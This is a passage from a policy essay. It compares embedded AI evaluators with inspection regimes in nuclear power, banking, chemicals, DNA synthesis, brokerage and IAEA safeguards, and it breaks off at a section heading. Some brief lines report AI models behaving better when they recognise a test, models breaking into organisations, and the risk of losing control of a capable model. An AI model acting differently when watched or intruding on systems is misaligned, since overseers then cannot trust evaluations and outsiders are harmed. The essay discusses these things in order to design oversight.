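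In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed a better answer, in which each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. It was the only one of his three steps that Anthropic would take alone. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

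On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

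These arrangements go well beyond an ordinary test before release, in which an assessor may have a few weeks with a nearly finished model. An assessor inside the company can see whether a training run has started and whether staff have moved to safety work. The arrangements also go further than the White House accord requires. Two competitors have now let in the same organisation, which weakens the common objection to international inspection that no developer would let outsiders near its secrets.

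How much an inspection reassures a rival depends on how good the inspectors are. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is holding back, and the inspectors never accuse an honest company. In the assurance game, their all-clear raises the developer's confidence above the necessary two-thirds only if they would catch more than half of all cheats. If the developer initially puts the chance at 20%, they would have to catch more than 87.5%. Two rival governments might well start with even less confidence in each other.

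Delaying inspectors' reports could undermine an agreement on the pace of AI development. If OpenAI resumed training and had the report of this delayed by a month, a competitor might spend that month holding back alone. Redacting the size or date of a training run could do similar damage, though a company might reasonably consider those details confidential. The agreement would need to list in advance a few facts that inspectors could always report immediately, such as whether a large run was under way. Their other findings could wait for review.

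Anthropic compares the METR staff working inside it to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the two are more alike in daily access than in authority. A bank examiner works for a public regulator, and the bank cannot lawfully remove the examiner. METR is a nonprofit, and its staff are inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. If they found that Anthropic had broken a promise, they could publish the finding but could not stop a training run. METR also depends on a small number of companies for access to the models it studies, which gives it a reason to avoid conflict with them, even if its staff are honest.

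Amodei's November essay proposes that the United States legally require embedded evaluators and testing, with a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up. Companies could then no longer refuse inspectors, and they would face the penalty needed to make restraint worthwhile if the payoff for proceeding alone is 5. Such a law would not by itself reassure another country, and neither existing arrangement covers a Chinese developer.

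For now the arrangement lasts only while the host company consents, so it is a working model of access but not of compulsory inspection. Voluntary access still helps in the assurance game, because a company that expelled its evaluators would alarm its rivals and every government watching, and they could respond before it had gained much. A company could avoid that alarm by gradually narrowing the evaluators' scope, or by moving sensitive work to a project outside it. Publishing each agreed scope and every later change would make this much harder to do unnoticed, with very little burden on the companies.

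## What happened when other industries' safety practices became international rules

American nuclear power companies began letting in outside inspectors, many of them from other power companies, more than forty years before AI companies did. This arrangement later spread abroad, as did capital rules based on banks' own risk models, a safety code from the chemical industry and a method of screening orders for synthetic DNA. The results of these practices, and of the American brokers' regulator that Hassabis wants to copy, differed widely.

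### Nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They did so because an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, quotes INPO's founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

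The US Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. Its *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in about 2011. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing its findings. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

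INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own jointly, also considered the grades when it set premiums, and charged the best plants less. It required each company to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever tried to leave INPO.

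INPO had no legal authority over the companies, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. That authority belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, does its own inspections and imposes penalties. Both bodies put pressure on the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

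American plants improved a great deal. Mike Wallace, a former power company executive, reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011) that a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and 91% thirty years after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to none. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO rather than from the NRC or growing experience. Even an INPO executive, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the power companies' own staff "the bulk of the credit".

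Companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since fewer shutdowns meant more electricity to sell as well as a safer plant. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

The system depended on secrecy, and INPO argued that companies would be less candid if it published its reports. But GAO found about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

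After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which also sends teams of peers to inspect plants. It covers more than 400 reactors and, since a recent change, collects about 60 performance measures from them each quarter, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. It inspects plants less often than INPO does, every four years with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. No international regulator backs WANO, so a plant that ignores its advice answers only to its own country's regulator, which may be weak.

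When a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, the plant's owner was a member of WANO. WANO's members responded by unanimously approving reforms, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. Peer reviews became more frequent and began to cover how operators manage the design features that keep a plant safe. WANO still does not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). That is a serious gap, because Fukushima's flood defences were part of its design, and a well-trained crew could not make up for their inadequacy.

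INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Most of the dozens of companies hoping to build reactors have never built one, and an adviser to one of them said it was too early to commit. The NRC's chairman has justified plans for fewer government inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If new companies stay outside INPO while the NRC inspects less, both industry and government oversight will weaken.

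### Banking

The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from different countries agree on common rules, was founded in 1974 after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. Its first capital rules, issued in 1988, set the minimum amount of owners' money a bank needed to absorb losses. The rules weighted all company loans equally, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to a healthy company as to a failing one.

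Basel II, published in 2004, tried to correct this by letting large banks, with a supervisor's approval, use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. In the advanced version, banks also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. A common formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

Under the formula, banks needed less capital if they made more optimistic estimates of default risk. For a $1 million loan to a large company, on Basel II's standard assumptions about losses and repayment time, a bank needed about $74,000 of capital if it estimated the yearly chance of default at 1%, and about $56,000 if it estimated 0.5%. Halving the estimate therefore freed about a quarter of the capital for other business.

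American investment banks adopted a similar approach in 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, let them assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. One of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008. Days later the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, wrote that the bank's capital had stayed well above the Basel II standard. By the autumn he had ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The Oil Spill Commission cites the programme as a warning against self-policing without a regulator.

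After the crisis, the Basel Committee examined how consistent the banks' models were. Much of the variation in their results reflected differences in what the banks owned, but some came from differences in modelling. In 2013 the committee reported that, for the most extreme of 32 large banks, modelling choices alone could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. In 2017 it agreed that a bank's models could no longer reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. It also stopped banks from using their own models for some kinds of risk, including losses from fraud and failed internal processes.

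Strong public authorities backed Basel II, and supervisors had to approve banks' models. It still went wrong because each bank built the model that determined its own costs and understood it better than its supervisor did. Frontier developers, such as Google when it redefined its weapons threshold, are in a similar position because their own test results determine which safeguards they need.

The 2017 floor would be easier to apply to AI than the original rules. A regulator could require certain protections, such as a minimum level of security for model weights, for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A developer could then add protections based on its own tests, but could not use those tests to remove the required ones.

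### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a safety code called Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry's main association adopted it in 1989. It has since spread to more than fifty countries. The American version contained over 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress with no outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

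In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code had reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

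Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that the code did not help than that it did harm. Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the code had not caused.

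Later research is more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership made accidents 69.3% less likely. That was about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, although another statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66.

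These results are compatible. An accident can wreck a company's own plant and kill its employees, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If that explains the difference, a voluntary code works best where safety is already in the company's interest. Harm from a misused AI model would fall mostly on outsiders, so the pollution result may be the better guide to how well a voluntary code would prevent it.

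From 2005 the American association required its members to be certified by a third party. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Illinois will soon require audits of whether AI companies follow their own rules. The certification study suggests that such audits may not make models safer unless the rules are good.

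Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that before Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical company cut the share prices of others in the same branch by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible once the programme existed. Investors may have been right to worry less, if accidents had become rarer. But the companies had come together because they feared paying for a rival's accident, and a code that calms investors faster than it reduces harm weakens that motive.

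Official recognition of Responsible Care did not depend on good results. Responding to later findings by Lenox, an industry spokesman pointed out that the 2002 World Summit in Johannesburg had recognised it as a leading initiative (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Coglianese and Nash (2006) also note in *Management-Based Strategies* that the code had much in common with the accident rules that Congress later wrote into the Clean Air Act. An industry code can therefore be useful to legislators even when it does little as a voluntary scheme.

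### DNA synthesis

Dozens of companies make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. DNA synthesis is the closest of the five cases to existential risk, because an engineered pandemic could spread worldwide from one release.

In 2009 several leading producers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. Members compare each ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and investigate or refuse suspicious orders. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

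Would-be attackers who can find out which companies do not screen will order from one of those, so screening by companies with 80% of the market could stop far fewer than 80% of attackers. AI developers with weak safeguards create the same problem.

Screening can also fail where it exists. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The experiment showed that a written screening protocol was poor evidence of protection, though it did not release a virus.

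The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in Geneva in 2024, is trying to make screening universal. It develops standards and gives away screening software so that small producers do not have to build their own. It cannot inspect producers or punish those that do not screen. Governments have begun to use their spending power instead. Under American rules from 2024, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace those rules before they were established.

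In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of the genes for them. The software's developers updated it before the results were published, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Publishing all the data would have helped attackers, so IBBIS also controls who may see the sensitive parts. An international body could control access to secret AI tests in much the same way, although governments would have to trust it much more if its tests could stop a model's release.

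### American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is funded by the industry it supervises, but the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. In 1938, after the stock market crash and the Depression, Congress allowed brokers to form associations to police themselves under the SEC. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when two such regulators merged. It writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms, examines their records, and can fine brokers or ban them from the business. The SEC approves the rules and hears appeals.

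This system regularly deals with ordinary misconduct but has missed some very large frauds. Allen Stanford sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit before the SEC stopped him in 2009. FINRA's own review found that at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005, and that its staff had doubted whether it had authority over the certificates. An AI standards body whose rules covered only public release could make the same mistake with a model that a company used only internally.

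FINRA's powers come from the state, and courts can limit them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked it from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The body Hassabis proposes would have comparable power only once its tests became compulsory. It would also have far fewer members. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms with little effect on its budget, but an AI body might depend on five or six developers for most of its money.

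The Oil Spill Commission recommended a safety institute for oil drilling that would be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and had opposed stronger safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all lobby on AI law, so a standards body they create would also need to be separate from their lobbying.

FINRA is the weakest precedent for international rules because it has remained a U.S. body. A broker in Frankfurt who serves only clients in Germany does not have to follow its rules.

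### The conditions for success, and whether frontier AI meets them

| Case | Does one firm's accident hurt the rest? | Who inspects? | Who can punish? | Are there small failures to learn from? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, severely | Permanent staff and peers, on site | The regulator, and the insurer through its prices | Many | Large improvement, with a strong regulator also at work |
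| WANO | Yes | Peers, every four years | National regulators of varying strength | Many | Nearly worldwide access, but Fukushima still happened |
| Basel II | Yes | Supervisors who review banks' models | National supervisors | Many defaults, few crises | Inconsistent models, which the committee later restricted |
| Responsible Care | Yes, especially after Bhopal | At first, nobody from outside | The association, which expelled no one | Many | No detectable cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
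| DNA synthesis | Probably | Nobody, as a rule | A few governments, mainly as customers | Mostly staged tests | Wide but uneven screening |
| FINRA | To some extent | Its own examiners | FINRA and the SEC | Many | Routine enforcement, with some large frauds missed |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Unclear | Assessors whom companies invite | The European Commission; US powers are limited | A growing number | Too early to tell |

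INPO, the clearest success, met all four conditions, and Responsible Care did worst on pollution, where it had neither outside inspection nor punishment. But five cases cannot prove which conditions matter, and Basel II met most of them. Companies also did better when safer plants were more profitable, as in nuclear power. Another lesson from Basel II is that companies should not control the measurements that determine what the rules require of them.

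Frontier AI only partly shares the first condition. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. The incidents of 2026 have not yet had that effect. Four months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, investors invested $81 billion in the company. AI developers also sell similar products to the same people, so they may see a rival's accident as an opportunity. American power companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they gained no customers from another company's troubles and lost little by showing that company how they worked.

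James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to a shared crisis, one strong industry leader and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. AI companies have had several incidents but no crisis that threatened to close them all.

Competition also makes peer inspection harder. A team of engineers from Google could probably judge OpenAI's safeguards better than any civil servant, but it would also learn OpenAI's secrets. The Oil Spill Commission found the same difficulty in drilling, where companies worried about protecting their technology and about antitrust law. It also noted that American nuclear plants were few, stayed in one place and used a small number of known designs, while drilling technology kept changing. AI is more like drilling than nuclear power in these respects.

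The assessors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI avoid part of the problem because they do not work for a competitor. An international body could extend this by combining permanent and borrowed staff, as INPO does. It could pay a permanent core industry salaries and borrow engineers from developers, without assigning those engineers to their employers' closest rivals.

The European Commission, California and the US government each have some power to punish or restrain AI companies, but no worldwide body does. Roberts and Ziosi observe in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that standards meant to protect outsiders usually need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. The experts they interviewed said few organisations had adopted the existing international standards for AI.

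The history of coal ash, as recounted by the Oil Spill Commission, is a warning against leaving this condition until later. After political opposition had stalled regulation of the toxic ash from American power stations, the power companies offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. This is stronger evidence of a voluntary scheme taking the place of binding rules than any yet available for AI, although the political opposition came before the voluntary plan.

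Insurance might supply some of the missing pressure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends that governments require developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Such an insurer would have good reason to inspect them, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. But it would have no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limits. If a policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, and it would pay nothing after human extinction because nobody would be left to file a claim. Premiums can therefore encourage developers to prevent large accidents, but the gravest risks would still require direct regulation.

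*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because we learn something by finding out why a policy would not transfer. By that standard, INPO is a good source of individual practices, such as mixed inspection teams and private grading in front of rivals, but a poor model to copy as a whole. Its method also depended on having many minor faults to learn from.

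### When the first accident could be the last

Most of these institutions were founded after a disaster. The US Navy, for example, lost a submarine to causes other than combat about once every three years between 1915 and 1963, when the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy set up a new safety system within 54 days, and by 2011 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Learning from disaster in this way would be impossible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to set up a new system.

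A record without major accidents gives little assurance that the risk is low. Wallace notes that American reactors had run for 400 reactor-years without a major accident before Three Mile Island. Suppose the chance of a major accident was 0.75% per reactor-year, which would mean about three accidents every four years among 100 reactors. The chance of getting through 400 reactor-years without one would still be (1 − 0.0075)⁴⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the record before Three Mile Island could not confidently rule out a risk that high. Frontier AI developers have far fewer years of experience, and their models change from one year to the next. The fact that extinction has not happened is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because anyone who looks back will find the same thing whether the risk was low or high.

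INPO had few disasters to learn from, so it studied small faults. When relief valves had incorrect settings at three plants over several years, it warned all the other plants. Each plant alone might have treated its own valve as a minor repair. AI companies could pool their incident reports in the same way, and an international body that saw them all could notice a pattern that no single developer would.

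Tracking small faults helps prevent disasters only if both have the same causes. BP reported in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in a decade. During that decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout followed in 2010. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI company could likewise make its models give fewer harmful answers without getting any better at keeping a very capable model under control.

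Unlike valves, some AI models behave better when they recognise a test, so the number of recorded faults could fall even if models had not become safer. In that case, a regulator who relaxed the rules after a year with few recorded faults would be making a mistake.

Staged attacks are the best substitute for real accidents, and experience with DNA synthesis shows that they can work. The MIT and Microsoft experiments exposed weaknesses before anyone is known to have used them to start a pandemic, and software developers fixed much of what Microsoft had found. But testers can stage only the attacks they think of, and they cannot safely stage a loss of control over a dangerously capable model. An international body would therefore have to require the developer to prove such a model safe before anyone trained or used it. INPO never had to work that way, because its members could survive an accident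 like Three Mile Island and learn from it.

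## Whether rules made for willing companies can bind states

A company that writes a safety framework chooses its own rules and can change them, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would have to bind governments that expect each other to cheat. OpenAI's founders in 2023 and Altman in 2026 both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent, but company practice resembles only one of the agency's two very different jobs.

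### The two jobs of the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, publishes safety standards for reactors, nuclear waste and radiation. Regulators and engineers from countries with nuclear plants draft them, drawing largely on experience of running and supervising the plants. The standards are mostly advisory. A state must follow them in projects that the agency helps with, and many states copy them into national law, but the agency cannot punish a government that ignores them. Foreign experts will review a plant's safety if its government invites them.

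The agency's other job is to check that states are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its nuclear safeguards inspections rest on treaties, chiefly the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors do not judge whether a plant is well run. They keep accounts:

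unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 530 kg left, so if inspectors measure 527 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That is worrying because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. But the gap may mean nothing, because measurements accurate only to 1% could be off by about 5 kg. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

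| | IAEA safety standards | Nuclear safeguards inspections | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Operators' and regulators' experience | Treaties between governments | Developers' experience |
| Assumption about the party under inspection | It wants to avoid an accident | It may be lying | It wants to avoid an accident |
| Who admits the inspectors | The government, by invitation | The government, under a treaty | Usually the company, by invitation |
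| What the checks produce | Expert advice | An account of material | Test scores and expert judgement |
| What follows a bad result | Recommendations | A report to the Security Council | Usually a decision by the company |

An international body could turn company practices into advisory standards with few changes, as OpenAI proposed in September 2026. Such standards could prevent accidents in countries that want to prevent them. They would do little for a government that suspected a rival of secretly building a dangerous model, because the rival's own staff would choose which model to test and what to report. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to what that government would need, but they are there because the companies agreed to it.

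Nuclear safeguards inspections are a weaker precedent than people often suggest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and these accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. The IAEA has therefore never inspected the weapons programmes of the two countries that lead in AI. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side inspected the other, is a better precedent for binding the United States and China.

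### Why some nuclear agreements failed and others held

Many works in Hatz's review of nuclear analogies discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, and AI changes faster than institutions do. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Several works advise against copying any single institution whole, and some expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead.

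Two cases in the review concern what makes rivals agree at all. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz discusses, think Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT succeeded two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. On this reading, better inspection methods would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

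Inspection methods matter more once both sides want a deal. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. One stage of a banned Soviet missile looked much like a stage of a permitted one, so American inspectors stationed outside a Soviet factory used X-rays to tell them apart. According to Hatz, Hickey concludes from this treaty that engineers should make permitted AI systems easy to distinguish from restricted ones. That is difficult because a developer can turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with further training, without any visible change to the chips.

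### Military and secret projects

A company's safety framework does not cover a model that an intelligence agency trains in a classified facility. It may not even govern how a government uses the company's own products. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that insists on its own rules can therefore lose the work to a supplier that sets fewer limits. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

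UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If so, an agreement that excluded military projects would omit some of the models it most needed to cover.

Secret projects can also escape inspectors who do their job well. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it all accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large undeclared weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, but each state decides whether to accept it.

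Outsiders trying to detect AI training would have to look for the buildings, chips and electricity it uses, because training leaves no trace like the particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall where uranium has been enriched. That may be enough to find the largest projects. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

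A smaller training run would be much easier to hide. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, in under ten months. With cooling, they would draw roughly 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. A monitoring system that could catch a government racing for the lead might therefore miss one a few years behind.

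### Results that governments will not share

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, commits them to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. It also envisages a public repository for material such as red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. But the findings that matter most for existential risk are likely to be sensitive. A government that learns from a test that a model can break into power grids has learned about a weapon it could use and a weakness in its own defences, and it has reasons to hide both from a rival.

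The United States faced this problem when it considered sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia and China. Ding, in a study that Hatz reviews, found that complex technologies were the hardest to share. Sharing them required close technical cooperation, which took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are probably hard to share for the same reason, since a second laboratory needs the first one's methods to repeat them.

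Nuclear experts have partly solved the problem of inspecting material from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on instruments that would examine plutonium from warheads and show only whether it met agreed criteria. A sealed computer could likewise run an agreed test on an AI model and report only a pass or a fail. Each government would have to trust the computer, and inspectors would have to know that the developer had submitted its best model. A rival government would also learn from a fail that the dangerous ability was achievable, which might encourage it to build the same thing.

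Secrecy may protect less than governments expect. Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies got through the security around the American atomic bomb project, and argues that the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak too. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage a government's internal deliberation and the trust it needs to cooperate with others. A government that classified all its results could end up with rivals close behind it and no basis for an agreement with them.

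### What inspectors could count

Belfield would base international inspection on computing power, because it is physical, expensive and easy to measure. The supply of advanced chips is also more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each sensitive nuclear good under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only 1 to 3.

An inspector could keep accounts for computation much as the IAEA does for plutonium:

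computation = number of chips × top speed of each × time × average share of that speed in use.

A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, can do about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days at 40% of top speed. If the operator's declared training runs and customers account for 70% of that, the other 30% is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for the whole training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Monthly accounts of computing use would therefore have to be fairly precise.

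Inspectors might be able to check for undeclared training runs without reading anyone's data. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Belfield would also give every advanced chip a unique identity, record each change of owner and check a random sample. Chips are easier to account for in this way than plutonium because they can be counted individually.

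The model itself is much harder to account for. Plutonium that leaves one place must turn up in another, so a theft shows as a gap in the accounts. Someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the original in place. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, in a paper that Hatz reviews, that this kind of copying has no direct parallel with nuclear material.

Computation is also only a rough guide to danger. A limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium stays equally dangerous from one year to the next. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, if developers could spread training across many sites, or if extra computation stopped making models better.

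Company evaluations could help inspectors verify a treaty on AI. Inspectors would first use chip accounts to find where someone had trained a large model, then use capability tests to find out what it could do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that rules for frontier development can be written so that outsiders can verify and audit them. But the nine elements that METR found in company frameworks include nothing on accounting for chips or computation, so negotiators would have almost nothing to borrow for the part of a treaty that corresponds to nuclear safeguards inspections.

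### Developers and countries that never join

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty can still count as a success, since about 190 states belong to it and very few have acquired weapons. An agreement on existential risk might fail even with so few exceptions.

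Belfield proposes using the supply of chips to persuade countries to take part. National safety institutes would test models together, agree on common rules, and then begin monitoring compliance and trying out inspections of data centres. These steps would lead to an International AI Agency, which would also help spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a regulatory system certified by the agency could not import advanced chips.

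That would put real pressure on a country that buys its chips abroad. It would put little on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and the pressure on China would fall as Chinese chips improved. A club of chip suppliers would also divide the world into states with and without access, and many governments have long complained of a similar divide between the nuclear powers and everyone else. Belfield's fourth institution, a partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, might look to Beijing like another Baruch Plan. The partnership's plan has five phases, and agreements with adversaries come only in the last.

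Governments can also put pressure on developers by restricting access to their markets. In November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that developers should have to accept the principles agreed in Paris before they could sell in participating countries, allAfrica reported. This proposal has the same gap as Hassabis's for the American market, and it would put no commercial pressure on a military laboratory, which has no customers.

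### The case for preparing the tests first

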